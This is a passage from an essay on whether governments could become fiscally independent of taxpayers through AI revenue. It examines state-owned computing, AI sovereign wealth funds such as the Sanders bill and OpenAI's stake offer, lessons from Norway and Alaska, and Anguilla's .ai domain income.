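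The former Soviet states provide a better comparison because they inherited similar institutions but chose different forms of ownership. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept both ownership and control of their oil and gas. Jones Luong and Weinthal, in *Oil is Not a Curse*, treat Azerbaijan as a case of state ownership without control, because foreign companies ran the main projects, and Kazakhstan as a case of foreign private ownership. Russia sold most of its oil industry to Russian businessmen in the 1990s.

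When a state owns and runs its oil company, ministers can take money from it without a tax law. They can order it to sell fuel cheaply, hire supporters or pay for a stadium. Neither the ministers nor the managers gain much from clear rules, and the public comes to expect handouts instead of tax bills. When the owners are private and domestic, the government can't easily see what they earn and they can't predict what it will demand, so both sides gain from a written tax code. *Combating the Resource Curse* (Weinthal and Jones Luong, 2006) therefore recommends domestic private ownership for some countries, arguing that it fosters institutions that constrain leaders.

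Russia supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Private oil owners there wanted rules that bound the government, and after the financial crisis of 1998 their companies negotiated a simpler tax system with it. But the rules did not protect the owners once the government wanted the oil. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, and a state company later took over its main production unit.

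Part of the thesis also applies to computing. A ministry that owned a profitable AI company could use it to give free services to loyal regions or jobs to allies, and none of this would appear as a tax or a grant. To get the same value from a private company, the ministry would usually need a law or a contract that others could read.

But private ownership protects the owners first. AI profits currently go to a few companies. *Rethinking the resource curse*, an article from the same research project, argues that concentrated wealth makes a state poorer and dispersed wealth makes it richer. A tax code negotiated with five companies may be very clear but do little for anyone else.

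State ownership also looks less dangerous where institutions are strong. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc find that state ownership is an important channel through which natural resources affect development, particularly in countries with good policies and institutions. Norway's state owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor and direct stakes in oil fields, yet it still taxes its people. CSC publishes its accounts to the cent. The post-Soviet cases suggest what a state-owned AI company could become in a country with weak courts and auditors, more than what would happen in Finland.

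Foreign ownership would work differently for computing than for oil. Once a foreign company has drilled its wells, it can't move them, so the host government can demand a larger share. Political scientists call this the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company that has filled a data centre with chips is in the same position at first, but the host government's advantage fades within a few years because, as in Loudoun County, the company can put its next chips elsewhere.

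### Why a data centre is not an oil field

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, spends about $3.50 to get a barrel of oil out of the ground. When the barrel sells for $70, nearly all of that money is available for taxes, dividends and new wells. Owning computing is much more expensive.

Suppose a state borrows $100 billion at 4% to build data centres. It spends $70 billion on chips and other computer equipment that last five years, and $30 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20. Each year the costs are roughly:

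| | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Replacing computer equipment | $14 billion |
| Replacing buildings and power equipment | $1.5 billion |
| Interest | $4 billion |
| Electricity, staff and repairs | $2.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$22 billion** |

If the state sells $30 billion of computing a year and spends $22 billion to provide it, it has $8 billion left. If prices then fall by a third and costs stay the same, it loses $2 billion a year. Even if prices held, the state would need $27 trillion of data centres, nearly a year's US output, to raise $2.16 trillion a year, or 40% of US federal revenue.

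Computing differs from oil most in the cost of replacing equipment. CSC writes off a quarter of its machinery's remaining value every year, so after five years the machinery's book value is less than a quarter of its original price. In 2026 CSC was due to replace two national supercomputers opened in 2019 and 2020. Oil fields run down too, but the largest have produced for more than half a century.

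A state without its own chip industry also hands much of the profit to its suppliers. Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of its products. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure chips for the gigafactories (european.cloud, 2026). All three companies are American, and the chips will be too (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). Foreign suppliers, and the governments that control their exports, could therefore do more to interrupt this income than European taxpayers could.

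Rivals reduce the profit further. Nayebi uses a standard model of competition in which the profit margin depends on the number of equally large sellers:

**profit margin = 1 ÷ (number of sellers × how strongly customers respond to price)**

If a 1% price rise cuts the industry's sales by 1%, the second term is 1. Two sellers then keep 50 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, four keep 25 cents and ten keep 10 cents. The first few rivals cause most of the fall in profit. A state that entered a market with several strong AI companies would reduce their profits, and the tax it collects on them, while earning little itself. Oil producers also face competition, but OPEC's members can raise prices by holding back oil that rivals can't quickly replace.

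It is less certain whether a state could keep the skilled staff it needs. CSC spends about €79,000 a year per employee, including pensions, and only 4.6% of its employees left in 2025, so a public body can keep people who run supercomputers. Keeping the researchers who build the best models would be harder, because private companies have offered some of them pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Aramco also keeps its oil when a petroleum engineer leaves, whereas a researcher who leaves takes knowledge that a rival can use.

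### When the profits would last

A state could earn oil-like profits if it owned an AI system that nobody else could match. The price it could charge would depend on the customer's next best option. Suppose the state's system does work worth $100 to a customer, while a rival's does work worth $80 and costs $10. The customer gains $70 by choosing the rival, so the state can charge up to $30. If the rival's work becomes worth $95 at the same price, the state can charge no more than $15.

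Leads in AI have usually been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of most rivals for about a year after its release in March 2023, and competitors have caught up with newer models faster. A longer lead is possible if the best AI speeds up the development of its successor, or if its owner controls chips that others can't get. A state with such a lead would own something close to an oil field, because customers abroad would have to pay the price it set.

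The government could own computing and AI models sooner if it nationalised the leading companies. But the US Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and a company's market price already includes the profits that investors expect. The government would gain much only if AI proved more profitable than investors had expected. It could instead buy some of the shares and leave the companies in private hands, but the price would pose the same problem.

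Full ownership also adds less than it seems to. In Nayebi's model, AI needs to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation if the government captures 15% of AI income, and 3.2 times if it captures a third. Putting 100% into the same formula gives 1.6 times. Nayebi assumes that operating costs, including safety and compliance, use up 60% of the income. If nationalised companies were less efficient and costs rose to 75%, the requirement would be 2.1 times, which cancels about a third of the gain from moving from one-third capture to full ownership. A government could get most of the benefit from a well-enforced tax without running an AI company.

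A legal monopoly is the other way to keep profits. Governments have long reserved the sale of salt, tobacco or alcohol for themselves, and a government could do the same with medical AI or with all powerful models. A domestic monopoly would be much easier to establish than a worldwide lead, and a government might justify it on safety grounds. But the government couldn't force foreigners to buy from it. Its own citizens and businesses would provide the profit by paying high prices, much as they would pay a consumption tax, and the economy would suffer if those prices kept people from using AI.

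### The five tests

The table covers the ways ownership could bring in money or reduce spending. Whether free services pass these tests depends only on the spending they replace.

| | Who bears the cost? | Who can withhold the money? | Does it grow with citizens' prosperity? | Do citizens notice it? | Must the legislature vote on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling computing in a competitive market | Customers, and taxpayers if it loses money | Customers and chip suppliers | Only if customers are mainly at home | Mostly when it loses money | Yes, while it needs public money |
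| Selling an AI system that nobody can match | Customers, often foreign | Chip suppliers and key staff | Hardly | Rarely | Only if the profit goes through the budget |
| A legal monopoly at home | Domestic users | Users, by doing without | Yes | If they can see what others pay abroad | To create it, but perhaps not to set prices |
| Using AI in place of public employees | Employees who lose their jobs | AI and chip suppliers | No | When services change | Through the budget for pay |

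Selling an AI system abroad that no competitor can match would give a state the income most like oil revenue. This would be dangerous because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a state living on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. A government with a monopoly only at home would still need customers with money to spend, although they could not easily refuse to buy if they needed AI for their jobs.

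For now, legislatures have more say over public computing than over most taxes. A corporate tax continues until someone repeals it, but a public data centre that loses money needs a new appropriation every time its chips wear out. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU moved one gigafactory deadline to February 2027 so that member states could finish their national budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

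Parliament would lose that control if the data centre became profitable and the law let it keep its earnings. Those earnings could then pay for chips and new sites without money from parliament, and ministers could use whatever was left over, much as Prussia's ministers used the income from state railways. Legislators would have to settle where the profits go while the project still needs their money, because they would have much less bargaining power later.

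## Would a public fund that owns AI shares free a government from its taxpayers?

A state can own part of the AI industry without running any of it. It can hold shares in a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, and spend some of the returns. Several American politicians and at least one AI company want the United States to do this. Norway and Alaska already spend income from large funds built with oil money, so their experience shows what happens to taxes and politics when a fund covers part of a government's spending.

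### How shares turn into public money

A fund gets cash from its shares when companies pay dividends or when it sells some of the shares. AI companies pay little in dividends. Alphabet and Meta paid their first only in 2024, and Microsoft's annual dividend is less than 1% of its share price. Many AI developers are still losing money, and companies in that position normally pay no dividends.

Funds that support a government budget therefore tend to follow a payout rule. The government may take a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year, and the managers find the cash from dividends, interest and sales. The fund then changes in value roughly like this:

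**next year's fund = (this year's fund − payout) × (1 + return after inflation)**

If the fund earns 3.5% after inflation and pays out 3%, it keeps its value. If it pays out 5%, it shrinks by nearly 2% a year and loses half its value in about 40 years.

The state also has to get the shares in the first place, and there are four main ways:

- It can tax companies and require them to pay in shares. The existing shareholders bear the cost.
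- It can buy shares with tax revenue or borrowed money. If it borrows $1 trillion at 4% and the shares return 7%, it gains $30 billion a year, but it still owes the $1 trillion if the shares collapse.
- It can accept shares as a gift, which costs taxpayers nothing but may leave the government owing the company a favour.
- It can ask for shares in return for grants that it would otherwise have given away. Taxpayers have paid for these shares, though few will notice.

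### Half of every large AI company

The most ambitious American proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. It would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, large AI models or advanced robots. Companies would pay in new shares until the government held 50% of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and hand them over. The existing owners would keep their shares but would own half as much of the company.

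The tax, which Sanders calls one-time, would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, even to its own staff. If an AI company sold $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre, it would also have to give the fund $10 billion of shares for free. The fund would already own half the company, so private shareholders would bear $5 billion of that cost. AI companies raise money constantly, and many would probably borrow more to avoid the tax.

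Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the tax would apply only to the AI part.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose four members from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies with similar protection while they challenged their removal in court.

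The commission would vote the shares and send representatives to each company's board. Those representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even if that reduced profit.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments to Americans or on areas such as health care, education and housing. But the bill only authorises this spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money and decide how to divide it. Nobody would have a right to a payment.

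The bill might not survive in court. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer as an unconstitutional taking of property without compensation. They could also argue that it is a "direct" tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Sanders probably framed the transfer as an excise on AI activity, instead of a tax on owning shares, to avoid this second challenge.

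The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the same day, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### OpenAI's offer

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund as part of a set of policy ideas it describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in economic growth from AI. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the fund would hold "diversified, long-term assets" rather than only AI shares.

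In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The government would pay nothing for it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's.

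OpenAI had first approached the White House more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, raises the possibility that the company wants Trump's friendship or government contracts. OpenAI could have all of these motives, and a company that expects heavy regulation also has reason to want its regulator as a shareholder.

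### Trump's plans and the Intel stake

President Trump confirmed on 5 June 2026 that he was discussing government stakes with AI companies, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner in the industry, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts Trump's voluntary stakes with Sanders's compulsory tax.

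eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials considered putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in "Trump Accounts", the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details as of July.

In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, without mentioning AI. But a president can't create one by executive order, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The administration has instead acquired shares one company at a time.

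Its best-known purchase is a stake in Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, a deal that CFA Institute (2026) describes as an exchange of equity for grants. The money came from $5.7 billion of grants that Intel was due to receive under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip plants, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government paid $20.47 a share and released Intel from construction milestones attached to the grants.

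The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories. The legal basis for the deal is debatable because the CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department make grants, loans and "other transactions", but Congress never expressly told it to buy shares.

The deal covers about 433 million shares, so each $10 change in Intel's share price moves their value by about $4.3 billion. At the end of 2025, when Intel traded near $37, they were worth roughly $16 billion. That is an excellent return on paper, but Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government can't spend the gain until it sells shares or Intel resumes dividends.

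IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the federal government has since taken stakes in other companies, and that it approved US Steel's sale to Nippon Steel on the condition that it receive a "golden share" with special voting powers over US Steel. Owning part of the leading AI companies would go further. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* notes that the government has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms.

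### How much would these funds pay?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, values the fund at $7 trillion, based on share prices in June 2026. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. The table compares this with smaller stakes and with the fund needed to reach Luciani's 40% threshold, all at the same payout rate.

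| | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person | Compared with federal revenue in fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives 5% | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | 0.04% |
| Every company in Sanders's bill gives 5% | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 | 0.6% |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 | 6.5% |
| Fund that meets Luciani's threshold | $43 trillion | $2.16 trillion | $6,300 | 40% |

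Sanders's fund would take half of the AI industry but leave the US government almost as dependent on its taxpayers as before. If Congress used the $350 billion to cut income and payroll taxes, those taxes would pay for 58% of federal spending instead of 63%. If it mailed the money to citizens without changing taxes, income and payroll taxes would pay for 60%. The fund would have to be six times as large to reach the threshold.

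The fund may not receive even $350 billion. Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from dividends, but conceded that many AI firms make no profit. For the government's half to yield $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, about as much as all S&P 500 companies paid in 2025. If they paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive only $70 billion.

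Selling shares could make up the difference. The bill provides only that no payout may require a sale, which is less strict than the ban on selling that Roll Call reports. Even without selling, the commission could use its votes to push companies to pay larger dividends, which would leave them less money for research and data centres.

The shares would also lose value if the bill passed. Investors pay today's prices because they expect companies to pursue profit, and the fund's representatives would have instructions to put other goals first. Forcing the largest technology companies to break themselves up in 90 days would probably lower share prices too.

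A smaller payout would be safer. At 3%, the rate Norway uses, the same $7 trillion would yield $210 billion, or just under 4% of federal revenue.

### Norway kept its taxes

Norway's fund holds more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, while Sanders's would hold about $20,000 for each American. The Norwegian government puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests only abroad and owns small stakes in thousands of companies.

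In 2001 parliament endorsed a rule that the government's spending from the fund should, on average over good years and bad, be no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians put that return at 4% until 2017 and have put it at 3% since. The government may spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. The original budget for 2026 used about 580 billion kroner ($57 billion), or 2.8% of the fund, to pay for roughly a quarter of government spending.

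By law, only parliament can decide to withdraw money from the fund, and the money can go only to the government's budget. The government can't pay for a project directly from the fund, so a new road has to compete with hospitals and pensions for money in the budget.

Norwegians still pay heavy taxes. The standard rate of value-added tax is 25%, most employers pay 14.1% on top of wages, and people also pay income tax. Total tax revenue is about 40% of GDP, well above the OECD average, though that includes taxes on oil companies. Citizens therefore still have a good deal of fiscal leverage. The government loses money if they stop working, and most of them can see the tax on their payslips.

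But the rule limits the percentage of the fund that the government spends, not the amount, so as the fund grew, its contribution rose from around 2% of the economy outside oil in 2001 to around 13%. The economist Martin Bech Holte argued in a 2025 bestseller, *The Country That Became Too Rich*, that easy money had made Norwegian governments careless about costs and results. Other economists dispute how much of this the fund caused, but his argument resembles Borge and colleagues' finding that richer councils in the hydropower towns used their money less efficiently.

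### Alaska gave up its income tax

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution to require that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into it. By 1980, oil money was so plentiful that the legislature repealed the state income tax. Alaska also has no state sales tax, and it has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund since 1982.

For decades the earnings of Alaska's fund went mainly to dividends and back into the fund, while oil revenue paid for the government. Oil prices fell sharply from 2014, and in 2018 legislators passed a law letting them draw on the fund for the budget too. The yearly draw is now 5% of the fund's average value over five years. In fiscal 2025 this came to about $3.7 billion, nearly 60% of the state's unrestricted general revenue, which is the money legislators can spend as they choose. Oil supplied much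 of the rest. Alaska therefore comes closest to being a democracy financed by a fund, although its residents still pay federal taxes and many pay local ones.

The dividend now competes with public services for the same money. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 a person. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that an older law guaranteed the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the legislature must appropriate the dividend every year and the governor can veto it, so the amount citizens receive depends on what politicians agree to each year.

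The amounts have varied a great deal since. Sanders's bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Governor Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election after promising much larger dividends, then cut services to pay for them. His 2019 veto of $130 million for the state university started a campaign to remove him from office, and he later agreed to a smaller cut.

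Alaskans clearly notice this money, even though it didn't come from their taxes. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% rejected letting the state spend the fund's earnings on government. But the dividend seems to focus people more on the size of the cheque than on whether the state runs good schools. It also makes taxes very hard to bring back. The state House passed an income tax in 2017, but the Senate rejected it by 15 votes to 4.

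A deeper problem is that growth outside the oil industry can leave Alaska's treasury worse off, which Alaskan economists call the "Alaska disconnect". When a new business brings workers to the state, the government has to spend more on schools and roads but collects no income tax from them. This is Olson's argument in reverse, since a purely self-interested Alaskan government would have a financial reason to discourage new jobs.

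Norway and Alaska both filled their funds with oil money, and their citizens have different leverage over government mostly because the two made different choices about taxes. Two cases aren't enough to prove this, and Alaska, unlike a country, is under a federal government. Still, an American AI fund would create the same temptation to cut taxes, most obviously the income tax.

### Owning the companies and regulating them

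DeHaven's main objection to government stakes in AI companies is that a government can't regulate companies neutrally when it owns part of them. Leddy quotes DeHaven as saying that Washington already buys from AI firms, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute or subsidise them. DeHaven also argues that Norway and Alaska are poor precedents, because their governments already owned or controlled the resources that filled their funds.

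Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) gives an example of the conflict. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial stake in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. Washington had already delayed one model, GPT-5.6, days before OpenAI's offer became public, according to Tom's Hardware.

The conflict partly exists already, because the government taxes company profits at 21%. OpenAI's gift of 5% of the shares would raise the government's total claim to about 25% of profits. Sanders's bill, which would give it half the shares, would nearly triple the claim, to about 60%. These figures ignore deductions, which lower the tax in practice, but they suggest that the gift would add only a little to the existing conflict and the bill would add much more.

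Governments can also give the jobs of owning a company and regulating it to different people. Norway's trade ministry holds the state's shares in the oil company Equinor, the energy ministry makes oil policy, and a separate agency inspects platforms for safety. That arrangement works reasonably well for an industry whose dangers are familiar. It helps less if the whole cabinet needs the money.

Sanders deals with the conflict by ordering the fund's representatives to put safety and workers ahead of profit. That might work on company boards, but Congress would still stand to lose $350 billion a year, and voters would stand to lose the $1,000 each that they expect.

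American states faced a similar choice over tobacco. In 1998 they settled lawsuits against cigarette makers in return for payments of more than $200 billion over 25 years. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a large verdict for misleading smokers. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Although tobacco supplied only a tiny part of state budgets, more than 30 state attorneys general then sided with a company they had recently sued for endangering the public and asked the court to reduce the bond.

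Even Norway's cautious fund has changed its behaviour to keep its technology shares. Its ethical rules require it to consider selling its shares in companies that contribute to serious abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, some of which supply the Israeli government. Supporters of the suspension thought the rules had become unworkable for a fund meant to own a slice of the whole market, but Norway faced the decision only because it owned those shares.

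### Who uses the votes?

Voting shares could give politicians a way to control companies for their own purposes. American Action Forum expects suppliers seeking contracts with AI firms to worry more about their relationship with the White House than about the quality of their products. It also expects other directors to go along with the government's representatives for fear of retaliation. Because the same commission would have representatives on the boards of competing companies, those companies might act together. Sanders's bill forbids such coordination, but American Action Forum doubts anyone could enforce the ban when all the representatives have the same instructions.

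The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter, which would help to some extent. A government could also give up most of its influence, as the US government did with Intel, or cap its holdings. Norway's fund, for example, may own no more than 10% of the voting shares in most companies.

But a government can put pressure on a company without owning shares. Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign about two weeks before the government agreed to buy its stake. Tan kept his job, met Trump and made the deal. A government's promise not to use its voting rights means less when it can also impose tariffs or withhold contracts.

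Giving up the votes would defeat much of Sanders's purpose, because he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. He told reporters that this goes further than Altman's plan. Someone worried mainly about dangerous AI might accept considerable political interference in return for that power. But ordinary regulation could also block harmful AI, without making the government's budget depend on the companies it regulates.

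### When the shares fall

If AI shares fell, a government that had cut taxes or promised people $1,000 a year would have to replace the lost money from another source. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses, but that is true only in the sense that taxpayers would not have bought the shares.

The payout rule determines how quickly a fall in the fund's value would reduce the payout. Sanders's bill averages the fund's value over one year, while Alaska averages over five. If a $7 trillion fund fell by 40% and stayed there, Sanders's rule would cut the payout from $350 billion to $210 billion within about a year. With a five-year average, the payout would first fall to only $322 billion, which would give Congress time to adjust.

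Diversifying would reduce the risk, but less than it once did. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and six other large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the S&P 500's value. Norway's fund invests around the world, but its managers estimated in 2025 that a collapse in AI shares could reduce its value by about a third.

Governments still have a decent reason to hold AI shares. If AI replaces workers, governments that rely on wage taxes would lose revenue, but AI companies' shares would probably rise, so the shares would act as insurance. They would be poor insurance against an ordinary crash, because a collapse in AI investment could cause a recession and reduce wages at the same time as the shares lost value.

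In the early 19th century, several American states tried to live on income from canals and bank shares, and some used it to avoid taxing their citizens. New York collected no general state property tax for about 15 years. In the 1830s other states borrowed heavily for similar projects, hoping that profits would repay the loans. The boom ended, and by 1842 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted, and New York had brought back its property tax that year. As these governments turned back to their taxpayers, voters in many states used the occasion to approve constitutions that restricted borrowing or stopped the state from owning shares in companies.

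### The five tests

The table compares a fund like Norway's with one that controls a few AI companies, as Sanders proposes.

| | Passive, diversified fund | Controlling stake in a few AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Whoever paid to fill it | Existing shareholders, then anyone who invests later |
| Who can withhold the money? | Hardly anyone, though markets can fall | Key staff, chip suppliers and large customers |
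| Does it grow with citizens' prosperity? | Weakly, and hardly at all if it invests abroad | Only if citizens are the main customers |
| Do citizens notice it? | If it pays them a dividend | Yes, because the companies and the votes are controversial |
| Must the legislature vote on it? | Yes, if withdrawals go through the budget | To spend the money, but not to use the voting shares |

A diversified fund is better on most of the points that critics of government ownership raise. It can't easily favour one company, and no single company can coerce the government. But it does badly on the second test, worse even than oil. Oil workers can strike and foreign buyers can go elsewhere, but nobody can organise a boycott of several thousand companies in dozens of countries. Citizens can control such a fund only by electing the people who vote on withdrawals.

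In Norway, that vote matters more as the fund grows. Drawing 2.8% of the fund pays for about a quarter of the budget, so drawing about 4.5% would pay for 40%, which is Luciani's threshold, even if Norway produced no more oil. The 3% limit is a political agreement, not a law, so a majority in parliament could abandon it in an ordinary budget.

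## Can licences, royalties and fees on AI pay for a government?

Governments also earn money by selling rights that they control and could refuse to grant. A mining company pays a royalty on each tonne it digs out of public land, a phone company buys a licence to use part of the radio spectrum, and a drug maker pays to use a public laboratory's patent. These payments differ from taxes, which apply to things people may already do, and they often come from foreign buyers.

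Some fees only cover the cost of a service, such as printing a passport, so they don't make a government less dependent on its taxpayers. But a permission usually costs the state almost nothing to grant, so most of what a buyer pays for a valuable one is economic rent.

### Anguilla's internet domain

Every country and territory has a two-letter internet domain. Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with an elected government and about 15,000 people, received .ai in the mid-1990s because of its name. The domain earned little until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and companies around the world wanted addresses ending in .ai. *An AI-Powered Boost to Anguilla's Revenues* (Moreau, 2024) reports that a registration cost US$140 for two years and that about 90% of owners renewed. The number of .ai addresses passed one million in January 2026 (Sherwood News, 2026). At that price, they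 would bring in about US$70 million a year.

The figures for 2023 to 2025 in the table's first column come from Anguilla Focus' *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*. The rest come from the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Annual Economic and Financial Review 2025* (2025), whose 2025 figures are estimates. One US dollar is worth EC$2.70.

| | Income from .ai | Government's current revenue | Share from .ai | Taxes as a share of spending |
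|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | EC$20 million | EC$346 million | 6% | 127% |
| 2023 | EC$87 million | EC$397 million | 22% | 107% |
| 2024 | EC$104 million | EC$465 million | 22% | 85% |
| 2025 | EC$230 million | EC$579 million | 40% | 70% |

Anguilla's government therefore reached Luciani's 40% threshold about three years after ChatGPT's release, although Moreau reports that in 2024 the government expected the income to settle at around 15% of revenue.

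The last column gives an upper limit on the dependence share, because it counts all taxes, including those that tourists bear. The figure fell mainly because the government spent more. Taxes raised about EC$290 million in both 2022 and 2025, while spending rose from EC$229 million to EC$414 million.

Anguilla also cut taxes. It had introduced a 13% goods and services tax in July 2022 to repair its finances. A newly elected government took office in early 2025 and, on 1 August, abolished the tax on goods in five sectors, including shops and restaurants, and replaced the 13% charge on imports with a 9% one. Tax revenue fell by 9.1% that year, and the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank expected .ai income to make the loss bearable. In the Government of Anguilla's *2026 Estimates of Recurrent Revenue, Expenditure & Capital* (2025), the premier, Cora Richardson Hodge, credits the growth of other income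 partly to a "deliberate strategy to reduce reliance on traditional tax sources".

The new government cut a tax that people had complained about, which is hard to call neglect. But like Alaskans, these voters voted in a way that leaves them with less leverage later as taxpayers.

The central bank estimates that the government ran a surplus of EC$171 million in 2025, or 12.1% of GDP. Without the .ai money, it would have had a deficit of about EC$60 million. The government has used its stronger finances to pay down debt and to build an airport terminal, roads and school buildings. It has also repaired the hospital and made medical care free for children under six.

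The 2026 budget allows spending of EC$631 million, about 50% more than in 2025, and plans a deficit of EC$34 million. The government may not spend it all, because in 2025 it spent only 65% of its budget for construction and equipment. Raw Story's *New numbers from tiny Caribbean island reveal Trump's latest rebrand* (2026) reports that the .ai money goes largely into a sovereign wealth fund meant to cushion shocks such as hurricanes, but the 2026 budget seems to leave little to put in it.

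So far, Anguilla has become more independent of its lenders and of Britain than of its taxpayers. Britain limits the territory's net debt to 80% of a year's revenue, and in 2021 the debt was 165%. By the end of 2025 the government expected to hold slightly more in financial assets than it owed. Much of the early reduction in net debt came from tourism and the new sales tax, and .ai income then helped eliminate the rest.

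### How safe is the .ai income?

Anguilla collected EC$196.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anguilla Focus' *ai revenue on course to surpass 2025 after half-year total hits EC$196.8m* (2026). Raw Story gives a total of EC$244 million by the end of August. That means average monthly income fell from about EC$33 million in the first half to about EC$24 million in July and August.

Then, on 29 September, President Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Slovenia, which owns the domain .si, registered fewer than 2,000 new addresses in August and 46,066 in the month or so around the order, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI rename sends Slovenia’s .si domains to 20,000 in a day*. CircleID's *si Registrations Overtake .ai as AI-Related Domain Demand Shifts* reports that, at one seller of addresses, new .si registrations outnumbered .ai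 ones by about ten to one in the third quarter, whereas .ai had led by three to one at the start of the year.

Most of these buyers probably didn't abandon .ai. In September the same seller registered only slightly fewer .ai addresses than in an average month early in the year, and many .si buyers were speculators. Anguilla's technology minister, José Vanterpool, said .ai sales rose in September, and he expects the income to roughly double in 2027 as .ai expands into other scripts. But owners pay for two years at a time, so a drop in demand would take up to two years to show fully in the accounts.

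### What can 15,000 people show?

Anguilla's income from .ai web addresses in 2025 came to about US$5,700 per resident. That is close to the $6,300 per American that a public fund would have to pay out each year to supply 40% of US federal revenue. But the same income would be only US$5.70 per person in a country of 15 million, so no large country could fund its government from web addresses.

Anguilla shows that an elected government can reach the threshold within a few years, almost by accident, and that it may then cut taxes. We can't tell from Anguilla whether such a government would come to neglect its people, because the large revenue is only a few years old, Anguillians can easily meet their ministers, and Britain supervises the territory's finances. Tourism and related businesses also produce about 40% of GDP, so the government still needs residents who can run hotels.

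### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

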